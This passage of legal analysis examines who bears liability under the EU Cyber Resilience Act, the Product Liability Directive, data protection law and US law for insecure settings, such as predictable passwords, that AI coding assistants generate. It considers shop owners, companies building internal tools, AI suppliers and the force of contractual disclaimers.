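Suppose the owner of the web shop has an AI assistant write a stock-keeping program, then sells it as a download to other small shops. Under the Cyber Resilience Act she is its manufacturer, because she developed it, or had it developed, and markets it under her own name. The Act's definition doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code, and she isn't exempt if she can't program. The Act does ask member states to offer small firms guidance and support.

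From December 2027 she will therefore be legally responsible for the program's default configuration, including any password that the assistant chose. She already has to report attacks that exploit a flaw in the program. The Act applies only to commercial activity, so it probably wouldn't cover her if she gave the program away without trying to make money from it.

The Act's product rules don't cover her own web shop, because she sells goods through it and customers only visit the site. That could change if she added a shopping app for customers to download. The app would be a product, and a database it needs could count as part of it if she is responsible for developing the database. With a hosted service such as Supabase, the hosting company developed the database software, but she and her assistant created the tables and access rules. The Act's preamble gives examples of what counts and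 what doesn't, but it doesn't settle this mixed case.

She also has duties as a business that holds other people's information, regardless of who wrote the settings. The Act leaves the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fully in force. In California, separate legislation requires businesses to keep reasonable security for personal information about the state's residents, and lets customers sue if a breach of that duty injures them, according to the summary attached to Senate Bill No. 327.

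### A company that uses a coding agent internally

A company that builds a tool for its own staff isn't supplying that tool to the market, so the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers don't apply to it. The Act's preamble states this for public bodies that develop software only for their own use, and for private companies it follows from the definition of supply. The British regime doesn't apply either, because the company isn't offering a connectable product to consumers.

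Many of the exposures Red Access found therefore fall outside product law. A hospital that publishes its staff roster through an internal application may break data protection law, and larger organisations in important sectors have duties under the network security directive. But no law on defaults requires the internal tool itself to start out secure.

This changes if the company starts selling the tool, or builds the agent's code into a product it sells. The company then becomes the manufacturer of the whole product and must deal with flaws in every part, including components from other suppliers. It can't avoid this duty by showing that the agent wrote the faulty part.

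A company that loses its own business data because of an AI-generated setting can't claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. Any claim against the AI company would depend mostly on the contract between them.

### The supplier of the assistant

An AI company is clearly the manufacturer of its own assistant, but much less clearly the manufacturer of what the assistant writes. The Act's definition requires a manufacturer to market the product under its own name or trademark. OpenAI markets ChatGPT that way, but not the database file that one user receives. On this reading, the web shop's file has no manufacturer unless somebody sells it on.

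The Act may or may not cover the assistant itself. A coding agent that people install is a product, and the model it contacts probably counts as part of that product if the same company developed both, because the agent can't work without it. A chatbot used in a browser is remote software, so the same model could be covered when an installed agent uses it but not when someone types the same request into a web page. The Act also treats free and open-source software as non-commercial when its maker doesn't monetise it, which could exclude some open-weight models.

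Even if an agent is covered, lawyers could disagree about which configuration has to be secure. On a narrow reading, the duty applies to the agent's own settings, such as whether it asks permission before running a command. On a broad reading, it also applies to the settings that the agent writes for others. The broad reading has some support. The Act requires products to be secure in light of their risks and takes account of foreseeable use, and a weak password is a foreseeable result of asking an agent for a database. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because a product must have a secure configuration when it reaches the market, before the user's database file exists.

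The difference could matter before 2027. If attackers began logging in to databases with passwords that one agent tends to repeat, the broad reading might require the agent's supplier to report it within 24 hours. Under the narrow reading, the flaw would be in the users' databases and the supplier would have nothing to report.

A generated file could count as either a product or advice under the Product Liability Directive. A file that a chatbot displays, and that the user reads and saves, closely resembles information or source code, which the directive excludes. But an injured person may not need to prove that the file is a product. She could claim that the assistant was the defective product, because it presented a predictable password as random. An agent that sets up the database itself is harder to describe as an adviser, since its user may never see the file. Courts have not tested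 these arguments because the directive is too new.

In the United States, an injured person would rely on more general law. California's device law leaves other legal duties in place, so a negligence claim is still possible. The claimant would have to show that the AI company owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her loss. US courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. Published tests that found repeated passwords would at least help show that the harm was foreseeable. Consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, might apply if a company advertised its tool as secure to people who couldn't judge the result. How either body of law applies to generated settings is debatable.

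### What a disclaimer can exclude

EU law often doesn't allow terms like OpenAI's "sole risk" clause and its cap on liability. The Product Liability Directive prohibits companies from limiting or excluding by contract their liability to an injured person. If a court found that an assistant was defective and had caused someone to lose her family photographs, the "sole risk" clause wouldn't defeat her claim.

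Disclaimers have more force between businesses. A company that loses professional data has no claim under the directive, so a liability cap in its contract may determine how much it can recover.

A contract generally can't remove duties that regulators enforce, such as the British password rule. The EU's narrow exception for tailor-made products requires an agreement with a business user, so it wouldn't cover what an AI assistant writes for a hobbyist at home, though an AI company might argue that everything its assistant writes is tailor-made.

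The 300 customers whose addresses the attacker copied from the web shop never accepted OpenAI's terms or anyone else's, so a disclaimer doesn't block their claims. But they can't get compensation under the new directive for a leak alone. Data protection law is more promising, and the most obvious person to pursue under it is the shop's owner, because she decided to collect the addresses.
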